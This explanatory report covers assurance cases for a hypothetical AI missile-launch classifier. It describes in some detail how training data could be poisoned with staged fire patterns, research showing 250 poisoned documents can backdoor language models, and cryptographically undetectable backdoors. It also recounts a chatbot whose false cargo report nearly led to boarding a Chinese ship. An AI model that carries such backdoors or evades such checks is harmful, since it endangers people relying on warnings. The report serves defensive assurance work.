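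The software around the classifier is a more promising subject for proof because some of its requirements can be specified completely. Two examples are "if a message has an invalid signature, the screen shows no score from it" and "the classifier's output cannot remove an image from the operator's display". Proofs of these properties would support the claims about data links and limits on influence. They would not show that the classifier recognizes launches, so evidence for that must still come mainly from people trying to fool it.

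| Evidence | What it supports | Hidden assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on a benchmark | Known attacks usually fail within the benchmark's limit | The opponent uses known attacks and stays within the limit | The opponent designs an attack for this defence, or lights a bright fire |
| Adaptive attacks with full access | Skilled people who knew the defences found no weakness in the time they had | The opponent has no better methods and no more time | Somebody invents a better search method |
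| Hardware-in-the-loop and outdoor trials | Results from simulation carry over to real equipment | The trials resemble the opponent's sites, weather and missiles | The opponent stages a scene that the trials did not include |
| No successes in *n* attempts | The success rate is probably below 3/*n* for attacks chosen in the same way | The attempts are independent, and the opponent chooses attacks as the testers did | The opponent finds one attack that works and repeats it |
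| Randomized-smoothing certificate | The majority answer for one input survives every change smaller than *R* | The original answer was right, and the opponent's change is small in total | Two pixels change by their full range |
| Formal verification of the network | A stated property holds for every input in a stated set | The property is the one that matters, and the verification software is correct | The opponent stages a scene outside the set |
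| Formal proof about the surrounding software | The software handles every message and display as specified | The specification covers every path from the satellite to the screen | A genuine, correctly signed image shows a staged scene |

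## Evidence about the training data and the model file

Attack tests are meant to find weaknesses that training left in the hypothetical launch classifier by accident. An opponent who interfered with the training could have planted a weakness on purpose and would know exactly which scene to stage to trigger it. Testers would have to find that scene among all possible scenes.

### Ways to corrupt a model before it enters service

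The training data is the most obvious target. An insider at a supplier could alter recordings or their labels, but an opponent may also be able to manipulate the classifier without an insider, through genuine recordings with correct labels. Suppose a country lights four fires in a square near one of its launch sites on many nights over several years, and never fires a missile on those nights. The developers may well train the classifier on satellite recordings of the fires, because it must learn to ignore fires near launch sites. The classifier may then learn that a square of fires means no launch, and the country can later light the same square around a real one. The country could also prepare to fabricate a launch by burning a distinctive flare beside each of its test launches and later burning the flare alone.

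The developers could also import a weakness with a pretrained model. They might take a network that somebody else trained on millions of ordinary images and adjust it with their own recordings, which usually takes less data than training a new one. If the original network had a backdoor, the adjusted one may keep it.

Training also relies on software that the developers did not write, such as the libraries that do the arithmetic, the generator of random starting values and the tool that exports the finished network to C. An altered export tool could change the network's numbers after the developers' last test. Each update gives the opponent another chance to tamper, because retraining brings in new recordings and perhaps new tools.

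### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large training set dilutes a few bad examples. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and generally gave larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model with a working backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

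The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text for the largest models and 0.0035 percent for the smallest. In further experiments, including one in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off the German backdoor, so a tester who tried one would probably have noticed nothing. More training on clean data weakened that backdoor only slowly, which suggests that adjusting a pretrained model does not reliably remove a backdoor.

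The case for the launch classifier should not use the figure of 250, because Souly and colleagues studied language models and an image classifier might need more poisoned examples or fewer. Their warning about percentages is more useful. If 99.9 percent of the recordings in a training set of 500,000 (an invented figure) come from trusted sources, 500 could still be untrusted.

Audits by sampling have a different weakness, because auditors may examine an altered recording without recognizing it. If an insider has altered 250 of those recordings and auditors re-examine a random 1 percent of the set, the chance that their sample misses all 250 is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so they would probably examine at least one. But a genuine, correctly labelled recording of four fires would pass. The developers could learn more by poisoning copies of their own training set to measure how many altered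 recordings an attack needs and whether their checks detect them.

### Trust in the simulator

The developers have to simulate large attacks and untested missiles, so part of the case for the classifier becomes a case for the simulator.

Engineers would need to show that any simulator used to produce training data is accurate. To simulate the exhaust of an unfamiliar missile, they need its fuel, size and trajectory, and some of those figures come from intelligence that the opponent can influence. If the opponent tested its missiles with a brighter-burning fuel than it used in the deployed ones, even a simulator with perfect physics would produce the wrong plume. Engineers can test the simulator by predicting how new launches will look before they see the recordings, but good predictions for familiar missiles would be weaker evidence of its accuracy for unfamiliar ones.

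They would also have to show that nobody had tampered with the simulator. One altered line of code could put a faint pattern into thousands of simulated launches, so the simulator needs to be protected at least as strictly as the recordings.

Even a simulator that nobody has tampered with leaves traces in its output, such as noise that is slightly too regular. If most launches in the training set are simulated and most other scenes are real, the classifier can score well by recognizing these traces instead of the missile. The developers can reduce this risk by also simulating scenes without launches. They can also train a separate model to distinguish simulated sequences from real ones. If that model does so easily, the classifier may have learned the same traces.

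Tests that use the same simulator, including simulated attacks, would repeat its mistakes. The developers would need real recordings that they had kept out of training, and ideally a second simulator from a different team. One advantage of simulated data is that anyone with the code, the settings and the random starting values can regenerate a sequence and compare it with the stored copy, which is impossible with recordings of a real launch.

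### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that hidden triggers can be practically impossible to find by searching the finished classifier. They consider a client who pays an outside trainer for a model. A malicious trainer can use a secret key to turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x*′ for which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

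Their first method works on any model but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with the matching public key. In the launch classifier, the trainer could add a step that reads the last binary digits of the brightness values as a message and its signature. The classifier would reverse its answer if the signature were valid and otherwise give the same answer as the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two versions differ.

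A tester who could read the network's numbers might notice the added step. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from such a tester. Both types start with a layer of random numbers. The trainer uses the correct data and procedure but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution with a secret pattern. To find the pattern efficiently, a tester with the whole model and all its training data would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one type, the problem is about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

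The theorem does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and searches may well find crude ones. The result for testers with full access covers only the two simple types of model, and a practical launch classifier would probably have more layers. It also applies to a dishonest trainer, not to an attacker who can only poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that existing statistical checks would probably detect backdoors made by poisoning.

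This opponent would also have difficulty using the triggers. A country lighting fires on the ground cannot set the last digit of 81,920 brightness values, and noise in the satellite's detector would scramble those digits anyway. An intruder on the data link could set them, but under the threat model's assumptions, message signatures would expose the change. It remains an open problem whether someone could hide a backdoor equally well if its trigger were as coarse as four fires.

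It may be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. This works if the developers know how large a change the trigger makes, but a trainer who knows about the noise can design a trigger that survives it. Retraining may also fail, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it.

The proof assumes that the cryptographic problems are hard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack, discovered with AI, on lattices with a special structure. Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer and does not weaken lattices without that structure. The 2022 proof uses problems on unstructured lattices, so the attack does not invalidate it.

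A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a skilled and dishonest trainer hasn't hidden something in the model. The developers need to search the model and also account for how each part of it was made.

### What the weapons rules require against subversion

The US rules for nuclear weapons also combine the two kinds of evidence. The most relevant text is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (DOE Order 452.4E), which the department approved on 5 August 2026. It requires the department and its contractors to secure the supply chain and protect against parts with malicious content that could override or degrade a weapon's functions or the controls on its use. Cybersecurity must cover design, coding, purchasing, production and upkeep. The department and its contractors must also assess whether weapon systems, including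 their components and codes, have been "subverted or corrupted".

The order assigns much of this work to the Nuclear Enterprise Assurance programme, which aims to prevent, detect or mitigate subversion throughout a weapon's life. The programme covers both the weapons and the tools and equipment used to make and test them. The department must evaluate "documented evidentiary information" that nobody has subverted any of these. For a warning model, the equivalents of the tools and equipment would be the training computers, the simulator and the export tool. A developer who merely stated that no tampering had been found would not meet the order's standard.

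The order defines system assurance as "justified confidence" that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. It does not quantify that confidence, and it leaves the programme's detailed requirements to a separate directive. The order also includes mitigation, which is helpful for a learned model because limiting the damage from a backdoor may be more realistic than finding it.

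Like the other surety rules, the order probably does not apply to the launch classifier. The order's definition of critical command-and-control equipment includes equipment that transmits launch orders or selects targets, but does not mention warning sensors. The developers could still adopt the order's approach.

### Provenance, custody, retraining and rebuilding

Provenance is the history of each item in the training set: which sensor recorded it, who labelled it and what software has changed it since. Developers can use it to remove everything from a supplier they no longer trust. Provenance can't expose a genuine recording of a staged scene, because the recording's history is flawless, so the record should also state who controlled the scene. The developers could then train a second version of the model without any recordings from one country's territory and look for scenes where the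 two versions give different results. But those recordings are the best examples of that country's missiles, so the version without them may perform too poorly to field.

Controlled custody keeps the data and the model file unchanged after the developers receive them. A program computes a hash of each file, which is a short number that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does, and a responsible person signs the hash. Any change to a label could require two people from different organizations, because the threat model assumes the attacker can recruit someone in only one. Custody does not fix anything that was already wrong when the developers received it, and old recordings may have spent years on poorly protected computers before anyone signed their hashes.

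In independent retraining, a second team trains its own classifier with its own tools, labels and random numbers. If both classifiers run side by side, a backdoor in one will cause a disagreement when the opponent triggers it, even if nobody has found the trigger. This protection fails if the teams share a poisoned source, such as the same simulator or pretrained model. Classifiers without backdoors also disagree. At one sequence per second, a disagreement rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 86 disagreements a day, and a crew might start ignoring them.

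A reproducible build goes further and repeats the original training exactly. If independent reviewers get an identical file, they have shown that nobody altered the model between training and delivery. They should not accept the developers' random values on trust, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that rigged random numbers alone can hide a backdoor from testers with full access. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that the verifier supply the random values. Alternatively, the developers and reviewers could each choose a secret number, publish its hash, and reveal the number once both hashes are published. The training program would then start from the sum of the two numbers, which neither side could control.

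An exact rebuild also reproduces any poison in the data, as well as the effect of an altered tool if both sides use the same copy. Rebuilding with different tools might expose the alteration, but different tools can round numbers differently, so the files would no longer match exactly. The reviewers would therefore need both an exact rebuild with separately obtained copies of the same tools and a looser comparison with a version built using different ones. A launch classifier is small enough to make this practical. If the developers start with a pretrained model, the reviewers would have to rebuild that as well, which may be impossible if its makers kept their data private. Training from random starting values avoids this problem but requires more data.

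Together, these measures provide two independent checks against a swapped file or rigged starting values. The only check they provide against staged scenes that enter the training set as genuine recordings is the comparison with a version trained without those scenes. The second measure against that attack has to come from outside this branch, for example from limits on the classifier's influence.

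### When the cryptography beneath a signature weakens

Custody depends on signatures, whose security rests on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

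They did not name the weak algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in current use. But the Centre's chief technology officer would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

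Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from an advisory issued on 2 December by the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for sensitive US government systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the weak algorithms are elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, which many systems use for signatures. He bases this mainly on the agency's list of algorithms that organizations should look for in their systems. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin draws a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and adds that AI has apparently made no progress against RSA, an older algorithm that the agency still accepts. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified RSA and a larger curve, so he would expect the advisory to include them with or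 without a new attack.

Someone who could forge the developers' signature could replace one of the launch classifier's training recordings or its model file, and the replacement would pass every signature check. The threat model excludes forged signatures, and the claims about the data links and the model file both rely on that exclusion. If the data links and the model file use the same signature algorithm, one mathematical discovery could defeat both protections, so they would not count as two independent measures.

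The developers could sign everything again with a post-quantum algorithm, but only while they can still trust the old signatures. They cannot tell how long they have without knowing when the weakness was discovered, and a foreign laboratory may have found it earlier. If separate organizations held copies of the hashes on paper or unalterable discs, the developers could check the files without relying on any signature.

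New signatures would also give little protection if the equipment continued to accept old ones. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only after operators remove every vulnerable trust anchor, meaning a key that a system accepts as genuine without further proof. For the classifier, this means removing the old keys from every computer that loads a model file or receives satellite data, which some older equipment may not allow. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory tells operators to set priorities for equipment they cannot update. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

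The missile warning system's signature algorithms are not public. If its operators followed the agency's earlier guidance, they may already have avoided the smaller curves. Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although the work did not affect any production system. The case should therefore name each signature algorithm it relies on, assign someone to watch for attacks on it, and include the discovery of a serious weakness in it among the conditions for withdrawing the classifier.

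## Arguing from independent sensors and limits on the model's influence

Months of attack tests and backdoor searches may still miss a weakness in the hypothetical launch classifier. To cover that case, the developers can assume that an opponent completely controls the launch score and show that no score can by itself create or cancel a warning.

This is easier to test than the classifier's own resistance. Nobody can try every combination of 81,920 input brightness values, but the output is one number, which matters mainly for whether it reaches the threshold. In an exercise, testers can disconnect the classifier, type in any scores they like and record what the crew reports. They do not need to understand neural networks, and most of their results will still be useful after the developers retrain the model.

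If the case assumes that the classifier may be completely wrong, both of the independent measures that the surety rule requires must come from the rest of the warning chain. Against a fabricated launch, they could be the crew's own check of the unprocessed images and the radars' failure to detect a missile. Against suppression of a real launch, they could be the older rule-based software, which may still mark the launch, and the radars, which should detect the missile later. In its work on nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy treats two measures as a minimum and wants evidence that each is effective and independent of the others, so the case would have to do more than list them.

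### Why agreement between sensors protects only one way

A channel here means a sensor and the links, software and crew that turn its data into a report. Suppose the warning system has an infrared channel and a radar channel, and an attack of either type has a 1 percent chance of fooling each one, independently of the other.

If an opponent can fool each channel independently in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of a successful attack depends on how the commander combines their reports. When the commander accepts a warning only if both channels report a missile, an opponent who wants to fabricate an attack must fool both, which works in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent, of attempts. An opponent who wants to suppress a real warning needs to fool only one, which works in 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or 1.99 percent, of attempts, almost twice the rate for a single channel. If the commander accepts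 a report from either channel, fabrication works in 1.99 percent of attempts and suppression in 0.01 percent.

To protect against both fabricated and suppressed warnings, the system needs a third outcome. When the channels disagree, the commander could treat the event as unresolved, so that people investigate it and nobody may dismiss it just because one sensor detected nothing. An opponent would then have to fool both channels to fabricate or suppress a warning completely. Investigating takes time, however, and an opponent who can reliably fool one channel could create unresolved events at will until the crews stopped taking them seriously.

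### What has to be separate

| What must be separate | Shared cause an opponent would look for | Evidence the developers could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical effects | One object that produces both signals, such as a real rocket on a threatening course | Trials that record what each sensor detects while the other is being deceived |
| Data paths | A relay station or signature algorithm that both channels use | A map of every link, and drills in which testers corrupt one path |
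| Software | A common library, operating system or source of updates | An inventory of the programs in both channels |
| Training data | One simulator or intelligence estimate behind two learned models | The origin of every recording and every simulator setting |
| Human judgement | A score, or an intelligence report, that leads both crews to expect an attack | Exercises in which one crew receives false information and the other does not |

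Infrared and radar sensors detect different physical signals, but until the radars can detect the missile, a second satellite may be the only other source of evidence. Hayes notes that Strategic Command relies on stereo coverage, in which two satellites view the same event from different positions. This helps distinguish a ground fire from a missile, because two lines of sight can show that the heat source is not climbing. It helps less if the same classifier processes both satellites' images.

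According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes examines, the warning system sends event data over a fast path and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Once the fast message arrives, software at the correlation center discards the slow copy to avoid processing the event twice. The second path therefore protects against tampering only if the software compares the two copies first.

Shared training data becomes a problem if the radar crews get a learned model of their own. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that a model trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles may misclassify a new North Korean one. Two contractors who start from the same intelligence estimate could build models with the same blind spot.

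The infrared and radar channels also have to stay separate over time. Someone may later propose software that merges their data before either crew receives it, which would probably be faster but would also join the two channels at a single point. The Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office at Strategic Command controls changes to the warning architecture through review boards, which would need to know which separations the assurance case relies on.

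### One failure in ten with a shared cause

Suppose each channel still fails in 1 percent of attacks, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that affects both channels. Reliability engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause defeats both channels in 0.1 percent of attacks. The remaining failures, 0.9 percent in each channel, are independent and coincide in about 0.008 percent of attacks (0.009 × 0.009). In total, both channels fail in about 0.11 percent of attacks, about eleven times the 0.01 percent that full independence would give.

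Nearly all of that 0.11 percent comes from the shared cause, so improving the channels separately hardly changes it. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would only lower it to 0.10 percent.

Testing each channel separately cannot reveal a shared cause of failure, because each channel fails 1 percent of the time whether or not one exists. A reviewer who receives one test report for the satellites and another for the radars therefore cannot tell whether the joint failure rate is 0.01 percent or 0.11 percent. Finding out requires attacking both channels together. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the joint failure rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 such attacks without a success. That is feasible in a simulator but not with real radars and satellites, and the simulator might itself contain the shared cause.

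The 0.11 percent also applies only if the attacks are a random sample. Unlike a worn part, an opponent will search for the shared cause, because finding it defeats both measures. If the shared cause is a relay station that carries both reports, the opponent will attack the station instead of trying to fool the infrared detectors, and may succeed nearly every time.

Falcone and colleagues describe the safeguards in the nuclear architecture with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Adding slices usually helps against accidents, but an opponent will look for a place where the holes already line up, or bribe someone to make a hole through every slice.

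The case therefore needs a list of possible shared causes and a record of who tried to add to it. Those people should be assigned both channels together. If one team attacks the satellites and another attacks the radars, the teams may overlook the relay station that serves both channels.

### People as the second measure

Officials usually cite a human operator as the safeguard against a wrong output. Three Cold War false alarms are the best evidence for this safeguard.

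On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, learned that no sensor had detected a missile, and ended the alert within minutes, although fighters had already taken off. On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a faulty chip put false missile counts into warning messages, and bomber crews started their engines. But the counts kept changing and differed between command centers, and the sensors had again detected no missiles.

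On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, probably because sunlight had reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

In both American cases the error entered after the system had combined the sensors' data, so having two kinds of sensor did not protect anyone who looked only at the combined display. People caught the error because they could bypass that display and ask the sensor sites. Petrov had an expectation about how a war would start that was not built into the software. The history therefore supports human review much more strongly when reviewers have their own source of information than when they have only the screen.

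These false alarms were also accidents, caused by faults such as a bad chip and not designed to be believable. An opponent who has read about them would fabricate a plausible number of missiles, keep the counts consistent and choose a week when war already seemed likely. Every one of these alarms also showed an attack that was not there, so a person had an alarm to doubt. That would not be true if an opponent suppressed the warning of a real attack.

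Falcone and colleagues open with a fictional sergeant at a Colorado base in 2028 who can no longer check each alert against his sensor's raw data, because new machine-learning tools have made it inaccessible. He has less than two minutes to report. They argue that operators tend to overestimate a system's accuracy, especially when they are further removed from the original data. The rarity of attacks makes this worse. A program that always answered "no attack" would have had a perfect record in American missile warning since the 1950s, which would have given its operators good reason to trust it.

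Recent experiments on AI advice suggest the same. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton School researchers found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One also describes a Princeton paper in which a chatbot's agreeable manner gave users false confidence. A launch score contains no flattery, so the Princeton result probably does not apply to it. The Wharton result might, though trained crews who practise with wrong scores may behave differently from people using a chatbot.

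Speed weakens review too. In GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the US military's Maven targeting system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained language models, an average of one every 17 seconds. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson thinks their ability to cross-check is eroding.

#### The Chinese ship

A false output can get past human reviewers and spread widely. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, falsely placing components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

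*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes the account given by CNN's sources. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

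CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately comment. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure.

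If the account is right, this was an error, not an attack on the chatbot. Human review eventually caught it because somebody went back to the underlying intelligence. Before that, the analyst, the report's readers and the people who planned the boarding had all let it through. They all depended on one AI output, so their agreement added almost no evidence that it was correct. A ship also moves slowly enough to allow a late check, unlike a missile.

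The same kind of error could reach a warning crew indirectly. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI in neighbouring intelligence systems can shape nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing that AI was involved. If the infrared and radar crews have both read a false report that an attack is coming, each may interpret an ambiguous signal as a missile. Their judgements would no longer be independent, even if the crews shared no cables or computers. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Warning crews would then at least know which of their expectations to doubt.

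#### Judging before seeing the score

An obvious remedy is to have operators record their own judgement of a sequence before the screen shows the classifier's score. A wrong score then cannot influence the first judgement, and the records show how often operators change a correct answer after seeing the score. Open sources contain no trial of this in missile warning, so the developers would have to run one, with some crews seeing the score before they record a judgement and others seeing it afterwards.

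At the hypothetical rate of one sequence per second, each satellite would produce 86,400 sequences a day, too many for any crew to judge. If the classifier chooses which ones people examine, it influences the crew before anyone has seen a score. The older software would therefore have to keep making its own selection, perhaps with a random sample added to keep the crew in practice.

### Influence and benefit

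The less influence the classifier has, the easier the case becomes, and the less reason there is to install it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unaided crew would miss 50 faint launches and that the classifier marks 40 of them. If the crew report half of the marks they cannot confirm by eye, they report 20 launches they would have missed, but they also report half of the marks that an opponent fabricates in equally unclear images. If training makes them so sceptical that they report only a tenth of the marks they cannot confirm, most fabrications fail, but the classifier helps them report only four launches they would have missed. The crew cannot report only the genuine marks, because they would not need the classifier if they could tell which marks were genuine.

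| What the classifier may do | Benefit | What an opponent gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Record scores that nobody sees until later | Evidence about its performance | Misleading test results |
| Add marks that ask the crew to look | Earlier notice of faint launches | A way to distract the crew |
| Sort sequences by urgency | Less time spent on harmless events | A way to put a real launch at the bottom |
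| Remove marks made by the older software | Fewer false alarms | A way to hide a launch |
| Count as one of the two required confirmations | Faster warnings | Half of a fabricated attack |

Letting the classifier add marks but never remove anything is probably the best compromise. A mark would prompt a quick, reversible check, such as a second look at the images or a call to another sensor site, and the crew would report a launch only if that check supported it. Some of the 40 faint launches would pass the check, while a fabricated mark would usually take up a minute of the crew's time. The crew would still need permission to switch the classifier off if false marks became too frequent.

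This compromise gives up the reduction in false alarms, which is the most appealing benefit of AI here. Shanahan acknowledges that better early warning could make nuclear crises more stable, and fewer false alarms would be a large part of that. But the classifier can reduce false alarms only if its output can lead the crew to dismiss a warning, and an opponent needs that same influence to suppress a real one. A program office that wants fewer false alarms has to allow this influence and prove much more about the classifier. If the office doesn't allow it, it should not promise fewer false alarms in its budget request.

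### Not retaliating on warning alone

The demands on the classifier also depend on what a President might do with a warning. In 1979, the United States adopted a posture called launch under attack, which allows the President to order retaliation before the incoming missiles land. About 30 minutes are available, of which Falcone and colleagues allot at least five to the launch sequence.

They recommend replacing this with "decide under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The President could respond to a warning with a delayed order, which the forces would carry out later even if the President had died or communications had failed. The President could cancel the order if the warning proved false. In the meantime, more sensor data could arrive, or weapons could land. The United States already has satellites that detect nuclear detonations, so confirming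 an attack would not depend on interpreting a heat source.

This would make both kinds of attack on the classifier less dangerous. A fabricated launch would have to survive hours of checking instead of minutes, and hiding a real launch would matter less to the President because retaliation would no longer depend on the first few minutes of warning.

The main objection is that a country that waits may lose the ability to retaliate. Missiles could destroy the silos, kill the President and cut the links to the crews, and an adversary who expected this to work might be more willing to strike first. Falcone and colleagues answer with simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike. The simulations are a weaker answer to the loss of the President and communications, so the proposal includes an order that would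 remain in effect if both were lost.

But if a launch order takes effect unless somebody cancels it, an opponent can target the cancellation. Falcone and colleagues concede that an opponent might send a convincing false signal through several systems, provoke a launch order and then disrupt communications so that the cancellation never arrives. They reply that other ways of reaching the crews would still work because no real attack would have taken place. That may well be true against a terrorist group. But an opponent capable of deceiving several sensor systems at once might also have prepared to disrupt the other channels, and the cancellation path would then need its own assurance case.

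The classifier's developers do not set nuclear policy and cannot assume one that allows more time for a decision. They would have to write their case for a President who may decide within minutes, state that condition in the case's context, and have the case reviewed again if the policy changes to allow more or less time.

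## Recording doubts and stating the residual risk

The developers of the hypothetical launch classifier now have a long list of possible weaknesses. Their attack testers may have missed something, a backdoor may have survived every search, and the infrared and radar channels may share a cause of failure that nobody has thought of. Someone has to record these doubts, resolve as many as possible, and report the rest to an official who can refuse to field the classifier.

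### Searching for defeaters

The most relevant method is Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of the research institute SRI introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they check a case's logic, look for defeaters, estimate probabilities and assess the risks that remain. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning confidence that a claim is true and that no overlooked doubt would change that judgement. Developers naturally look for evidence that supports their claims, so the method depends on people who try to disprove them.

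A defeater can challenge an argument's claim, evidence or reasoning, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a staged scene that hides a launch from the classifier. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a fault in the attack simulator. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the failure of 200 random attacks doesn't show that a directed search would fail.

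*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist with seven categories: logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty. Several entries apply well to the classifier. One is the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, which means treating a claim as true because nobody has proved it false. This is a constant temptation after a series of failed attacks.

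The checklist is weakest on adversaries. It comes from only six safety arguments in ten papers, and many of its examples concern small drones. The category for adversaries has a single entry, "malicious intent", illustrated by somebody jamming a drone's radio. An opponent can also exploit doubts from the other categories. For example, a drone that cannot cope with strong wind may not encounter it by chance, but an attacker can wait for a windy day. The classifier's developers should therefore consider how each of the attacker's abilities in the threat model could make each claim in the claim tree false. With five branches and six rows in the threat model, they have 30 combinations to discuss.

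They should expect to find many defeaters. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports an average of 99 defeaters per case across six published cases. The case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider had 105, plus nine residual defeaters that the paper counts separately. If the classifier's case listed only three, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that the search had not been thorough.

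### How one doubt spreads up the tree

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give rules for how a doubt affects the rest of a case. Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on several others counts as true only if all of them are true, and otherwise it is normally unsupported. Even a vague note that something seems to be missing makes the claim it points to unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top claim.

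A doubt is refuted when somebody shows it is wrong, which restores the claim. A doubt is sustained when the evidence confirms it, and the developers must then change the argument or the system. Until a doubt is refuted or sustained, it is unresolved. Sustained and unresolved doubts both block the top claim.

Suppose a technician at an outdoor trial notices smoke dimming part of a rocket's plume. The attack simulator contains no smoke, so she attaches a doubt to the simulated tests. The claim that the classifier is right about every scene the attacker can stage is then unsupported, and so are the fabrication and suppression claims, which both rest on it. The fabrication claim loses its support even though smoke is more likely to hide a launch than to imitate one. It could have remained supported if the developers had written separate sensor claims for the two attacks.

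The testers then use an infrared projector to show 600 smoky launches to a spare satellite detector. The classifier misses nine that trained analysts can recognize, so the doubt stands. One developer objects that the projector is too dim to reproduce a plume behind smoke. This objection is a second-level defeater because it disputes the evidence for the original doubt. A few outdoor trials with real smoke produce the same misses, so the objection fails.

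The developers retrain the classifier on smoky scenes, and the testers restart their count from zero. The retrained classifier misses none of 600 launches. By the 3/*n* rule, its miss rate for scenes chosen in the same way is probably below 0.5 percent. The trials used smoke from three fuels, though, and an opponent could burn something else. Nobody can test every material, so a narrower doubt remains about whether the classifier would miss launches in smoke from untested materials.

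Assurance 2.0 allows the developers to mark such a doubt as a residual risk if they can justify treating it as insignificant. The rules then treat the doubt as false, so this one decision can make every claim above it true again without any new evidence. The decision needs at least as much scrutiny as a test result, and it is hard to justify when the doubt is about whether manipulation could hide a missile launch.

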